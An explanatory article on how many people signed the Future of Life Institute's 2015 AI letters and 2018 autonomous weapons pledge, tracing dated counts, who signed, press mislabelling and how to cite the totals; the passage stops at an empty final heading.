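# How many people signed the Future of Life Institute's AI letters and pledge of 2015–2018, and what the totals show

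## The three documents and what a signature on each one meant

Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected signatures for two open letters and one pledge about artificial intelligence. FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. At the time of the first letter, it was a volunteer organization concerned mainly with human-level AI, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

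Writers often cite these documents with some version of "thousands of AI researchers signed". Part of that phrase comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which includes the words "Thousands of AI researchers agree". Fox News' *No killer robots?* (2018) used "thousands of AI researchers" in its headline on the day of the announcement. The phrase doesn't specify what the researchers signed, which could be a recommendation about research, a request that governments outlaw a class of weapon, or a promise about the signer's own work. Someone could reasonably sign any one of these and refuse the others.

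### The January 2015 letter

FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It was FLI's first, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The programme had sessions on the economic effects of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, law and ethics, and whether an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving itself rapidly, far past human ability) is science or fiction (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The organizers admitted no journalists. An open letter circulated at the meeting, according to a participant's note on the site of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). FLI announced the letter on its website on 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015).

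The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has four paragraphs. The first two mostly cover the history of the field and its recent successes. In the third, signers recommend "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They add that there are concrete research directions people can pursue today, and refer to an attached document for examples.

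The letter does not call for a ban, a pause or any regulation, and it does not mention weapons, superintelligence or human extinction. (FLI's letter asking laboratories to pause large AI experiments dates from 2023.) Its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* made this point in January 2015, criticizing news outlets that had presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines. BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is typical of this coverage, although the signers made no pledge and wanted more research.

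Some of the confusion comes from the research priorities document attached to the letter, which is much longer and covers more topics. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed indiscriminate automatic weapons and loss of control over AI among the concerns "raised in the letter", but both are in the attachment. The attachment's short-term section covers labour markets, liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and four technical problems: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is the right one, keeping attackers out, and keeping humans in control. Its long-term section covers the same four problems for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

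Even there, the drafters mostly ask questions. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) asks whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, and whether a ban would be enforceable. It also asks how armed forces should fit the weapons into their chain of command if they are permissible. It argues that the probability of building very capable AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify some research now, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The version later printed in *AI Magazine* under the same title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) comes closest to discussing extinction when it quotes a Stanford study that asks whether superintelligent systems could one day threaten humanity. It also quotes an earlier expert panel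 that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

Russell and colleagues treat signing the letter as loosely endorsing this document, since they describe the signatures as support for the priorities it outlines. The letter's own wording is weaker, offering the document only as a source of examples. The document also changed. The earlier of its two versions is dated 23 January, twelve days after the announcement, and the *AI Magazine* version adds a question about whether autonomous weapons would become a favourite tool of oppressors or terrorists. It seems safest to read a signature as agreement only with the letter's four paragraphs. A researcher who thought loss of control very unlikely, or who favoured autonomous weapons, could have signed without contradiction.

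For a formal citation, readers can also use *AI Magazine*, which reprinted the letter in December 2015 as a letter to the editor from ten of the signers (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015).

### The July 2015 letter

Six months later, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the research priorities document, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher then at Australia's NICTA laboratory, presented a letter on a much narrower subject, AI weapons. They did so at a press conference in Buenos Aires during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a leading academic meeting. FLI had a smaller role than in January. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" the letter, and FLI hosted it and verified signatures.

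The date to cite for the July letter is 28 July 2015, which is given on the letter's own page and in Walsh (2015), *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*. Other sources differ slightly. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that the organizers submitted the letter on 27 July, and Tegmark, in a note dated 29 July, wrote that the press conference was "today". None of the "Published" dates on FLI's current web pages is the day of the announcement. They are 28 October 2015 for the January letter, 9 February 2016 for the July letter and 6 June 2018 for the pledge.

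The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) opens by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". It gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-set criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

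The signers then argue that such weapons are feasible within years, and that if one major military power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials, the signers say they will become cheap and common ("the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow"), and terrorists and dictators will sooner or later buy them on the black market. They add that most AI researchers have no wish to build weapons and do not want others to provoke a public backlash against the whole field by doing so. They conclude that governments should prevent the arms race through "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

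Each qualifier in that phrase narrows it, but the letter defines none of them. "Offensive" leaves room for defensive systems, and "beyond meaningful human control" could exclude weapons with some human supervision, though the letter doesn't specify how much is enough. Signers also did not object to all military AI, since the letter says AI can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians.

Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the vagueness was deliberate, because diplomats would need room to bargain over what counts as autonomous. He also conceded that existing "fire and forget" weapons sound a lot like autonomy. Critics saw the vagueness as a defect. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, traced the definition to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense and found that the letter's drafters had shortened it. The original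 covers weapons that need no *further* human intervention *once activated*, and expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override. They argue that on some readings, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time. The complaint is reasonable, and it affects what the signatures mean, because two people could sign the same sentence with quite different weapons in mind.

Press reports also conflated the two 2015 letters. GBH (2015), a Boston broadcaster, described the July letter as a forceful statement of concerns aired in "a similar letter in January". The letters shared some signers, but the January letter mentions weapons only in its attachment, which leaves a ban as an open question.

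### The 2018 pledge

Tegmark announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July 2018, again at IJCAI, this time in Stockholm. FLI organized it, and *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) names Walsh as another key organizer. Both individuals and organizations could sign.

The pledge has three parts. The first is a moral claim that people should never hand a machine "the decision to take a human life". The July 2015 letter makes no such claim and bases its case for a ban on the consequences of an arms race. The second part is a call on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against lethal autonomous weapons. The signers' text does not use the word "ban", although FLI's page separately lists thirty countries that have endorsed one. In the third part, which is new, the signers say that because such laws do not yet exist, they will "neither participate in nor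 support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons.

Conn describes the weapons FLI had in mind more fully, as systems that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This excluded the drones of 2018, because people controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

The pledge includes no monitoring, no penalty for breaking it, and no procedure for signers who change their minds. It also doesn't define "support", so a signer who writes general-purpose vision software that an arms maker later buys would have to decide alone whether that breaks the pledge.

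### What the signer gave up

The signers of the January letter gave up almost nothing by recommending research, and if anything the recommendation served their professional interests. That same month Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, which opened to grant applications from AI researchers on 22 January. The funding need not have influenced anyone to sign, but a signature is weak evidence of alarm, since a researcher with no particular worries could still welcome more money for work on reliable systems.

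Asking governments for a ban is a stronger act, because it means publicly taking a side on a contested policy. Signers who depended on military funding may have felt some awkwardness. But asking for a ban does not restrict the signer's own conduct. Russell told Communications of the ACM that the letter did not bind signers beyond urging a ban, and that a person could in theory work on AI weapons while arguing for a ban, for instance to defend a country against an unprovoked attack by a larger enemy.

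A signatory could also have serious doubts about the policy. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney, signed in 2015 because she found state-sponsored killer robots "a terrifying prospect". Two years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she called enforcing a ban "highly problematic" and worried that a ban might stop countries such as Australia from developing defensive robots.

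Signers of the pledge might give up something they would miss, and how much depends on who they are. An academic who works on machine translation sacrifices nothing by giving up lethal autonomous weapons. A robotics company with possible military customers gives up potential sales, and its promise has a wider effect than that of a single employee. Some signers promised more than the pledge required. In a statement that Conn reproduces, the company Lucid ruled out any use of its AI technology for weaponry, whether or not the weapons were lethal and autonomous.

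The promise is also narrower than it first looks. The Verge gives the example of a gun turret that picks out human targets while a person rubber-stamps each shot. A human still makes the final decision under FLI's definition, so a signer could arguably help build it. The military analyst Paul Scharre told The Verge that he doubted the pledge would have much effect. Tegmark presented the pledge as a move "from talk to action". That would be right for a company that turns down a contract, but for most individual signers the pledge was probably closer to a public statement of values.

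### The founders' letter of August 2017

People regularly mistake another document, released between the July 2015 letter and the pledge, for one or the other. Walsh organized it and released it at IJCAI in Melbourne on 21 August 2017 (still 20 August in the United States). It was signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to show that industry shared the concerns of the researchers who had signed in 2015, and to add momentum to stalled talks at the United Nations. According to UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban before then.

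The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is addressed to the states party to a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Their expert group on autonomous weapons was due to hold its first meeting the day the letter was released, but the meeting did not take place because some countries had not paid their dues. The founders urge the states to find means of preventing an arms race and "a way to protect us all from these dangers". They never use the word "ban", though it appears in the accompanying press release, as Fortune (2017) noticed, and in FLI's headline for Conn (2017), *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*.

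The number of signers also differs between sources. UNSW's page gives 137 founders from 28 countries, presumably a later count. The counter on FLI's page shows 110, which matches the number of lines in its list of names, but many of those lines name two or more founders of the same company.

The documents are easy to mix up because Walsh was an organizer each time, IJCAI was the venue each time, and several famous names recur. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Cambridge centre that had co-sponsored the Puerto Rico conference, described the July 2015 letter as addressed to the United Nations, although its text names no addressee. Fortune called the 116 founders "roboticists and AI researchers", which is true of some of them, but they signed as founders. If a source quotes the letter it means, the wording is usually enough to identify it, since Kalashnikovs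 appear only in the 2015 letter and "Pandora's box" only in the 2017 one. The phrase "third revolution in warfare" appears in both.

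## Finding the right count for the right date

All three documents stayed open for signatures after FLI announced them, and the totals grew for years. A count from a 2015 newspaper can be a twentieth of today's total, and writers often use today's total when describing 2015. FLI does not seem to publish a history of its totals. Earlier counts survive in press releases, news stories and copies of the letters on other websites, but some are undated. The size of an undated count indicates roughly when it was taken, assuming the total never fell.

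The totals for the July letter and the pledge can still change, because FLI was still inviting visitors to its website to sign both in 2026. The January letter's total, 11,251, is probably final. Its page had no such invitation, and the counter there showed the same total in September 2026 as FLI's index of letters had shown in May.

### The January 2015 letter

On 11 January 2015, the day of the announcement, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) put the count at over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers". It named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signers, so this figure wasn't limited to AI researchers in a strict sense. Three days later, the University of Washington wrote that two of its faculty had joined "hundreds of other researchers".

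CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* says more than 1,000 "technologists and researchers" had signed. The article is undated, but January 2015 is a fair guess because Galef's announcement on FLI's site lists CIO in its sample media coverage, alongside outlets that covered the letter that month.

Nearly 7,000 people had signed "by press time" for the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, which reprinted the letter, according to the editor's note printed with Russell and colleagues' article. Press time could have been weeks or months before the issue came out, which may be why the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a higher figure, 8,600, only a couple of months later. That is about three quarters of the letter's current total.

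The letter's page on the Future of Life Institute's site has two totals. The counter at the top shows 11,251, while a sentence above the list of names gives the total "to date" as "over 8,000 people". That sentence is still true, but it probably dates from around the turn of 2016, when the total was between 8,000 and 9,000.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), an academic survey of political campaigning by people who work on AI, also gives the old figure of "over 8,000" for the January letter. That doesn't mean the total was still near 8,000 in 2020.

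| Date | Count | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" | CSER |
| 14 January 2015 | "hundreds" | "researchers" | University of Washington |
| No date, probably January 2015 | more than 1,000 | "technologists and researchers" | CIO |
| Press time of the Winter 2015 issue | nearly 7,000 | everyone | Russell and colleagues |
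| Early 2016 | 8,600 | everyone | Future of Life Institute, annual report |
| September 2026 | 11,251 | everyone | Future of Life Institute, letter's page |

FLI's page gives no separate count of researchers for this letter, so nobody can correctly write that 8,000 or 11,000 "AI researchers" signed it.

### The July 2015 letter

For the July letter, FLI did list AI/robotics researchers separately from everyone else, whom it called "other endorsers". This helps a careful reader but also creates more ways to get the count wrong, and reports differed from the letter's release onward. Communications of the ACM reported more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers on 27 July. On 28 July, an article in The Conversation counted more than 1,000 researchers, while the Associated Press' *Say No to Skynet* (2015) counted 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts.

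Confusion between researchers and other endorsers probably explains part of the disagreement. Communications of the ACM counted Musk and Hawking among its 1,500 researchers, but FLI listed both men as other endorsers in an early copy of the letter, found in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. So the 1,500 looks like a total for both groups. The Associated Press' two figures also add up to over 1,300. The figure in The Conversation is harder to reconcile with the other two, because its writer mentioned Musk and Hawking separately from the researchers. The Associated Press may have used an older tally.

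A day later Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other signatories. These are the best launch figures to cite because they come from FLI, are dated and count researchers separately. The following week, Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* still used the older figure of "some 1,500" researchers, again with Musk and Hawking among them.

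A page from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has pressed for an international ban since 2013, seems to contradict Tegmark. *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) describes the letter's presentation as happening "today (28 July 2015)", yet opens with a count of more than 3,000 "artificial intelligence researchers, scientists, and related professionals", well above FLI's researcher count for the following day.

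An update at the foot of the same page gives 3,037 researchers as of 15 January 2016. Most likely, someone revised the opening sentence when they added the update and left the rest unchanged. Alternatively, "related professionals" might include some of the other endorsers, whose numbers were rising very fast on release day. Either way, the page is not a reliable source for a count of 3,000 researchers in July 2015.

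Three other snapshots have no date, but the numbers around them narrow it down:

- Portside's copy has 2,274 researchers and 12,904 others, or 15,178 in all. Both categories are a little above Tegmark's, so the copy dates from shortly after 29 July 2015.
- A copy of the letter from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, or 20,171 in all. The researcher count is below 3,037, so this one is from before 15 January 2016.
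- IT-Online, a South African technology news site, has 3,105 researchers and 17,701 others, which makes 20,806.

The last of these is the hardest to date. It must be later than 15 January 2016, and it fits Conn's statement on 20 August 2017 that over 20,000 people had signed the letter, including over 3,100 researchers. IT-Online also described the letter as "released to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons", which is true of the founders' letter of August 2017 but not of the July 2015 letter that the article reprints. The writer probably heard about the new letter and copied the old one. Late August 2017 is therefore the best estimate, though the numbers alone would also fit a date in 2016.

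| Date | AI/robotics researchers | Others | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | unclear | unclear | more than 1,500 (probably both groups) | Communications of the ACM |
| 28 July 2015 | 700 | more than 600 | over 1,300 | Associated Press |
| 28 July 2015 | more than 1,000 | no figure | no figure | The Conversation |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | over 12,700 | Tegmark |
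| No date, soon after 29 July 2015 | 2,274 | 12,904 | 15,178 | Portside |
| No date, before 15 January 2016 | 2,981 | 17,190 | 20,171 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | over 20,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Early 2016 | no figure | no figure | 21,000 (rounded) | Future of Life Institute, annual report |
| 20 August 2017 | over 3,100 | no figure | over 20,000 | Conn |
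| No date, probably August 2017 | 3,105 | 17,701 | 20,806 | IT-Online |
| Early 2020 | 4,500 | no figure | no figure | Belfield |
| May 2026 | no figure | no figure | 34,378 | Future of Life Institute, letter's page |

Growth was very uneven. Tegmark's figures add up to about 12,700 signatures on 29 July 2015, within about a day of the announcement, which is 37% of the 34,378 on FLI's page in 2026. A round figure of 16,000 signatures within three days also circulates. It fits the pace of that week and, if it is right, equals 47% of the 2026 total, but unlike Tegmark's figures, it still needs a dated source before anyone relies on it.

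By mid-January 2016 the letter had about 58% of its present total, and then it nearly stopped growing. If Conn's "over 3,100" means fewer than 3,200, fewer than 200 researchers signed over the next nineteen months. Signing must have picked up again later, because Belfield reports 4,500 researcher signatures by early 2020, and more than 13,000 people in the two categories combined have signed since the IT-Online snapshot. The 2017 founders' letter and the 2018 pledge may have led more people to sign the older letter, but this is a guess.

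Because of this history, the current total can be misleading. The sentence "34,378 people responded to the 2015 letter" suggests that everyone signed in 2015, but roughly two in five signed after 2016.

### What FLI's counter counts

The total of 34,378 on the Future of Life Institute's page includes people who aren't researchers, though it appears just below the heading "Autonomous Weapons Open Letter: AI & Robotics Researchers". Further down, a sentence that should give a number for each category reads only "signed by AI/Robotics researchers and others" in a copy from May 2026. The page loads its lists of names with a script, so the live version may be worth checking for the missing numbers. If they aren't there, the most recent researcher count is Belfield's 4,500.

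The Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference FLI held in 2017, also confirm that the counter can add the categories together. The principles were open to the same two groups, and 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed. FLI's index shows 5,720 signatories, the sum of the two. Belfield describes the principles as signed by "several thousand AI researchers", which seems to be the same mistake that the July letter's heading can lead readers to make.

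### The 2018 pledge

The early counts for the pledge are clearer. FLI's press release, on Conn's page of 18 July 2018, gives 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and, separately, over 160 organizations. Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported 2,460 individuals later that week. By September 2018 the number had risen to 3,089, the figure the European Parliament used in a resolution that month.

In April 2026, the counter on the Future of Life Institute's pledge page showed 5,218 signatures. The page described the signers only as "organizations and individuals", without numbers for either, and did not make clear whether the 5,218 included the organizations.

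The Asilomar counter adds its categories together, and the counter for the 2017 founders' letter seems to count lines in the list rather than people. If the pledge's counter works the same way, it counts every entry, whether a person or a company. This is weak evidence, because neither case involves a separate list of organizations. Counting all the individual names would settle the question.

A copy of the Future of Life Institute's list from November 2025 has about 260 organizations, so the number of individuals is either 5,218 or about 4,960, depending on whether the total includes the organizations. The difference matters little, because somewhat under half of the current signers had joined by launch day on either count. Calling the total "5,218 signatures" instead of "5,218 people" is accurate in both cases.

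| Date | Count | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2018 | 2,400 | individuals | Conn |
| Launch week, July 2018 | 2,460 | individuals | Rappler |
| September 2018 | 3,089 | individuals | European Parliament |
| April 2026 | 5,218 | signatures, possibly including organizations | Future of Life Institute, pledge page |

"Signatures" is also the safer word because a list can include the same person twice. According to the Future of Life Institute's page of signatories for the July letter, all published names go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. These checks don't catch everything. On the pledge's list of individuals, at least two professors appear twice, with their affiliations worded differently, and the list of organizations has an entry that reads only "founder". A few such errors hardly change a total in the thousands, but they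 are a reason not to treat the last digit as exact.

### How to cite a count

Four details make a count checkable:

1. **Document.** Give the title, or at least the month and year. "FLI's 2015 letter" could be either of two, and their totals differ by a factor of three.
2. **Category.** Write "researchers" only if the source separates researchers from other signers. If it gives one total for everybody, write "people" or "signatures".
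3. **Date.** Use the day on which someone read the count, which for a live counter is the day of your visit. If the source has no date, give a range or choose another source.
4. **Source.** Cite the page where the number appears, and save a copy if it is a live page, because the number may be different next month.

The misleading "Published" dates on FLI's pages are a particular problem in the third step, because they aren't the dates of the counts either. A citation that pairs 34,378 with "2016" or 5,218 with "June 2018" gives the wrong date for both the document and the count.

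A correct sentence for the January letter would be "In September 2026, FLI's website showed 11,251 signatures on its January 2015 open letter on research priorities for AI."

For the July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, the last dated count that lists AI and robotics researchers separately from other signatories is usually more informative than the current total. That count, from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people by 15 January 2016.

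According to FLI's press release, 2,400 individuals and over 160 organizations had signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge when FLI announced it on 18 July 2018.

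## Who the signers were: researchers, other endorsers and organizations

FLI separated AI/robotics researchers from other signers only for the July 2015 letter. For the January letter and the pledge, readers have only a total, a list of names and whatever the signers wrote about themselves.

### The July 2015 letter

Three copies of the letter give separate totals for researchers and other endorsers, and the share of researchers is almost the same in each. Portside's copy has 2,274 researchers among 15,178 signers (15.0%), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' copy has 2,981 among 20,171 (14.8%), and IT-Online's has 3,105 among 20,806 (14.9%). So FLI listed about one signer in seven as a researcher, although the letter's title calls it an open letter "from AI & Robotics Researchers".

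Researchers' share of the signers was probably much higher at release. They made up about half in the Associated Press' launch-day figures (700 researchers and more than 600 others), but about 13% in Tegmark's figures a day later. Most likely the organizers collected signatures from colleagues before the announcement, and the public signed afterwards.

Nobody can calculate today's share of researchers without a current count of them. If the share is still 15%, roughly 5,200 of the 34,378 signers are researchers, but this figure should be cited only as an estimate. Belfield's count of 4,500 researchers in early 2020 is compatible with it, since 4,500 is 13% of the current total and more researchers may have signed since.

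It's also unclear who counted as a "researcher". FLI manages the list, according to its page for the letter, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots attributed its two figures to FLI, but FLI does not seem to have published any criteria. Its staff may have sorted the names, or signers may have chosen a category when they filled in the form.

In Portside's copy, the names FLI put under "Other Endorsers" include Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the linguist Noam Chomsky, an actress and an editor at *Nature Biotechnology*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is also there, although his entry mentions membership of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, so membership wasn't enough to count as a researcher.

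More surprisingly, "Other Endorsers" also includes Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious. His entry gives no job or affiliation, so whoever sorted the names may not have recognized his, or he may have picked the wrong category himself. Mistakes in the other direction are just as possible, because nothing shows that anyone checked whether people who called themselves researchers were researchers. The 15% is therefore the share of signers whom FLI listed as researchers, and the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

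The researchers included many of the field's leaders. Six of the first seven researchers listed are past presidents of AAAI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also counted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and 21 of his staff among the signers. The Campaign noted that much of the media attention went to Musk, Wozniak, Hawking, Chomsky and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. FLI had listed all five as other endorsers.

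### The January 2015 letter

The best evidence on who signed the January letter is the editor's note in *AI Magazine*, printed with the letter by Russell and colleagues when nearly 7,000 people had signed. The editor listed twenty of the ways signers described themselves. "Computer scientists" comes first, followed by innovators, entrepreneurs, statisticians and journalists. Teachers, students, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals appear further down. "AI researchers" isn't one of the twenty, although plenty of signers would fit the description. The editor gave no numbers for each description, so the note shows that the signers were a mixed group but not what share came from each background.

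Below the note are the names of about 110 of the "earliest signatories". They begin with Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and soon reach the following people:

- Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, and two former AAAI presidents, Eric Horvitz and Tom Mitchell
- Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell
- DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman
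- Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the deep learning methods behind most modern AI

These names are good evidence that some of the most senior people in the field supported the letter. Readers can infer little from them about the other signers, because 110 people are less than 2% of 7,000. The letter also circulated at FLI's Puerto Rico conference before anyone else could sign it, so many of the early signers were probably people FLI had invited or already knew.

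Even this short list includes people who aren't AI researchers, such as Musk, Hawking, the geneticist George Church and a law professor. A dozen of the 110 gave their affiliation as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations that studied risks from advanced AI. Those signers knew the subject well, but their support is unsurprising.

The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter lists most of the same names in the same order, but under the heading "Prominent Signatories". A reader who sees that heading might take all 11,251 signatories for eminent scientists.

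Anyone could sign the January letter. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, published a few days after the letter, told readers that they could add their names, and its writer had already done so. The July letter's 15% share of researchers is a poor guide to the share in January. The January letter asked for research funding and attention, which may have appealed to a more technical group, and it got far less of the sudden public response that lowered the share of researchers in July. Finding the January share would require classifying everyone on the full list by their self-description.

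### The 2018 pledge

FLI did not separate researchers from others among the individuals who had signed by launch day. These individuals came from 90 countries and the organizations from 36, according to Conn.

The list of individuals in the Future of Life Institute's copy from November 2025 opens with DeepMind's founders, Musk, Jeffrey Dean of Google, and Bengio, followed by a long run of computer science professors and engineers. Later entries include a barista, a dishwasher, a school bus driver and many students. Hundreds of these later entries give only a name, so it is not possible to sort all the signers by occupation from the list.

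The list seems to run roughly in order of signing. If so, the 2,400 people who had signed by launch day probably included a larger share of researchers than those who signed later. The launch figure would then be better than the current 5,218 for claims about AI researchers, though neither is a count of researchers.

Counts of organizations vary more than counts of individuals:

| Date | Count | Description | Source |
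|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2018 | over 160 | "AI-related companies and organizations" | Conn |
| 18 July 2018 | more than 100 | "tech organizations" | The Next Web |
| July 2018 | as many as 160 | "AI-related companies" | Gizmodo |
| July 2018 | more than 170 | "organizations" | WHYY |
| November 2025 | about 260 | entries in the list | Future of Life Institute |

WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*, an NPR story, attributed its figure to the pledge. The reporter probably read the live page after FLI had finished its press release, when a few more organizations had signed. The Next Web's *DeepMind, Skype, and Tesla founders pledge never to build killer robots* (2018) gave a lower figure that is true but imprecise. Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons* presented FLI's "over 160" as a maximum and omitted the words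 "and organizations".

Figures of 150 "companies", 240 "tech organisations" and nearly 300 organizations also circulate. The first could be an early or rounded count, and the second could date from any time between the launch and 2025. "Nearly 300" is harder to explain because it is well above the number of entries in the 2025 copy. None of the three is worth citing without a date.

"Companies" is wrong in any case. Many of the signatories are companies, from DeepMind and Clearpath Robotics to small consultancies, but the list also includes:

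- universities, such as University College London and La Trobe University
- learned societies, such as the European Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Brazilian Computer Society
- campaign groups, such as Article 36 and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Land Mines
- political parties, including the California Transhumanist Party
- a religious order, the Sisters of St. Francis
- FLI itself

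The list's entries, about 260 in all, represent somewhat fewer than 260 independent bodies. Two companies appear twice, and one entry reads only "Journal". The Brazilian Computer Society and its robotics council signed separately, as did Universidade NOVA de Lisboa and its computer science laboratory. One man signed as an individual and gave as his affiliations a political party and an educational institute that are both on the list of organizations, so he may well account for three signatures.

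Each organization has one entry on the list, whatever its size. University College London, which employs thousands of people, counts the same as a consultancy with a single employee, and most of the university's staff presumably had no say in its decision to sign. An employer's absence from the list also doesn't show that its staff objected. Google's DeepMind signed, but Google as a whole is not on the list, even though more than twenty people who gave Google as their employer signed as individuals.

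### How the press labelled the signers

Reporters made two mistakes repeatedly. They counted famous signers as AI researchers, and they described everyone who signed as an expert.

Communications of the ACM (2015) made the first mistake a day before the July 2015 letter's official release, and it appeared again in the headline of Meyer's (2018) story on the pledge, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*. The story correctly reported "over 2,400 individuals", but most people who saw it would have seen only the headline. Musk was connected to the field as a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, but that is different from doing AI research.

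The second mistake distorts the numbers more. The Next Web reported that "2,400 researchers" had signed the pledge, and Gizmodo's headline read "Thousands of Top AI Experts", although the article more carefully described many of the signers as prominent researchers and engineers. FLI was not to blame, since the title of its press release lists companies, researchers, engineers, scientists, entrepreneurs "and Others".

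FLI's president, Tegmark, was less careful in 2015, when he told VICE Motherboard that the July letter came from "the AI experts who are building the technology", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That fairly described the researchers who had launched the letter, but not most signers. Tegmark himself was listed among the other endorsers. The following week, Peter Asaro wrote in Scientific American that many of "those who know the most about AI and robotics" had signed, and gave the total as more than 17,000. If 15% of the signers were researchers, that would be about 2,600 people.

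Even on the day the July letter was released, some outlets correctly distinguished researchers from other signers. GBH attributed the letter to "researchers and concerned citizens", and The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* distinguished the researchers from the celebrities.

### Whether the signatures are real

FLI now describes its checks on emails, spam and duplicates in the same words on the lists for both 2015 letters. According to the January letter's list, FLI also marks some signatures as "verified", meaning that it has contacted the signer directly or found a public statement by the signer online.

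Email verification shows that someone controls an address, and staff review can remove obvious jokes, but neither check would establish that a signer is, say, a professor of robotics.

It's also doubtful that FLI applied the same checks in 2015–2018. The notice has no date, and the identical wording suggests that FLI wrote it once and added it to older lists. On the pledge's list, at least five people appear twice in a row with exactly the same name and description, which a working duplicate filter should have caught. FLI must have done some checking, since it is credited with "signature verification" on the July letter's page, but how much is unknown.

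The documented false signatures are from a later letter, FLI's 2023 call for a pause in large AI experiments. Before its release, the list of signers was headed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates, but FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed that both signatures were fake, according to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* added China's president Xi Jinping and LeCun, and cited The Guardian's explanation that FLI had not checked signers well enough. FLI's current checks either did not exist in March 2023 or failed to stop these signatures.

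No similar case seems to be on record for the two 2015 letters or the pledge. This is fairly good evidence that the famous signatures are real, because newspapers printed those names at once and anyone listed falsely had good reason to object, as LeCun did in 2023. LeCun is listed on both 2015 letters, but he did not sign the 2023 one. The evidence is much weaker for unknown signers, since hardly anyone would notice a false name. A few invented signatures would not change the totals much, but nobody appears to have audited the lists.

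### Why the three totals cannot be added

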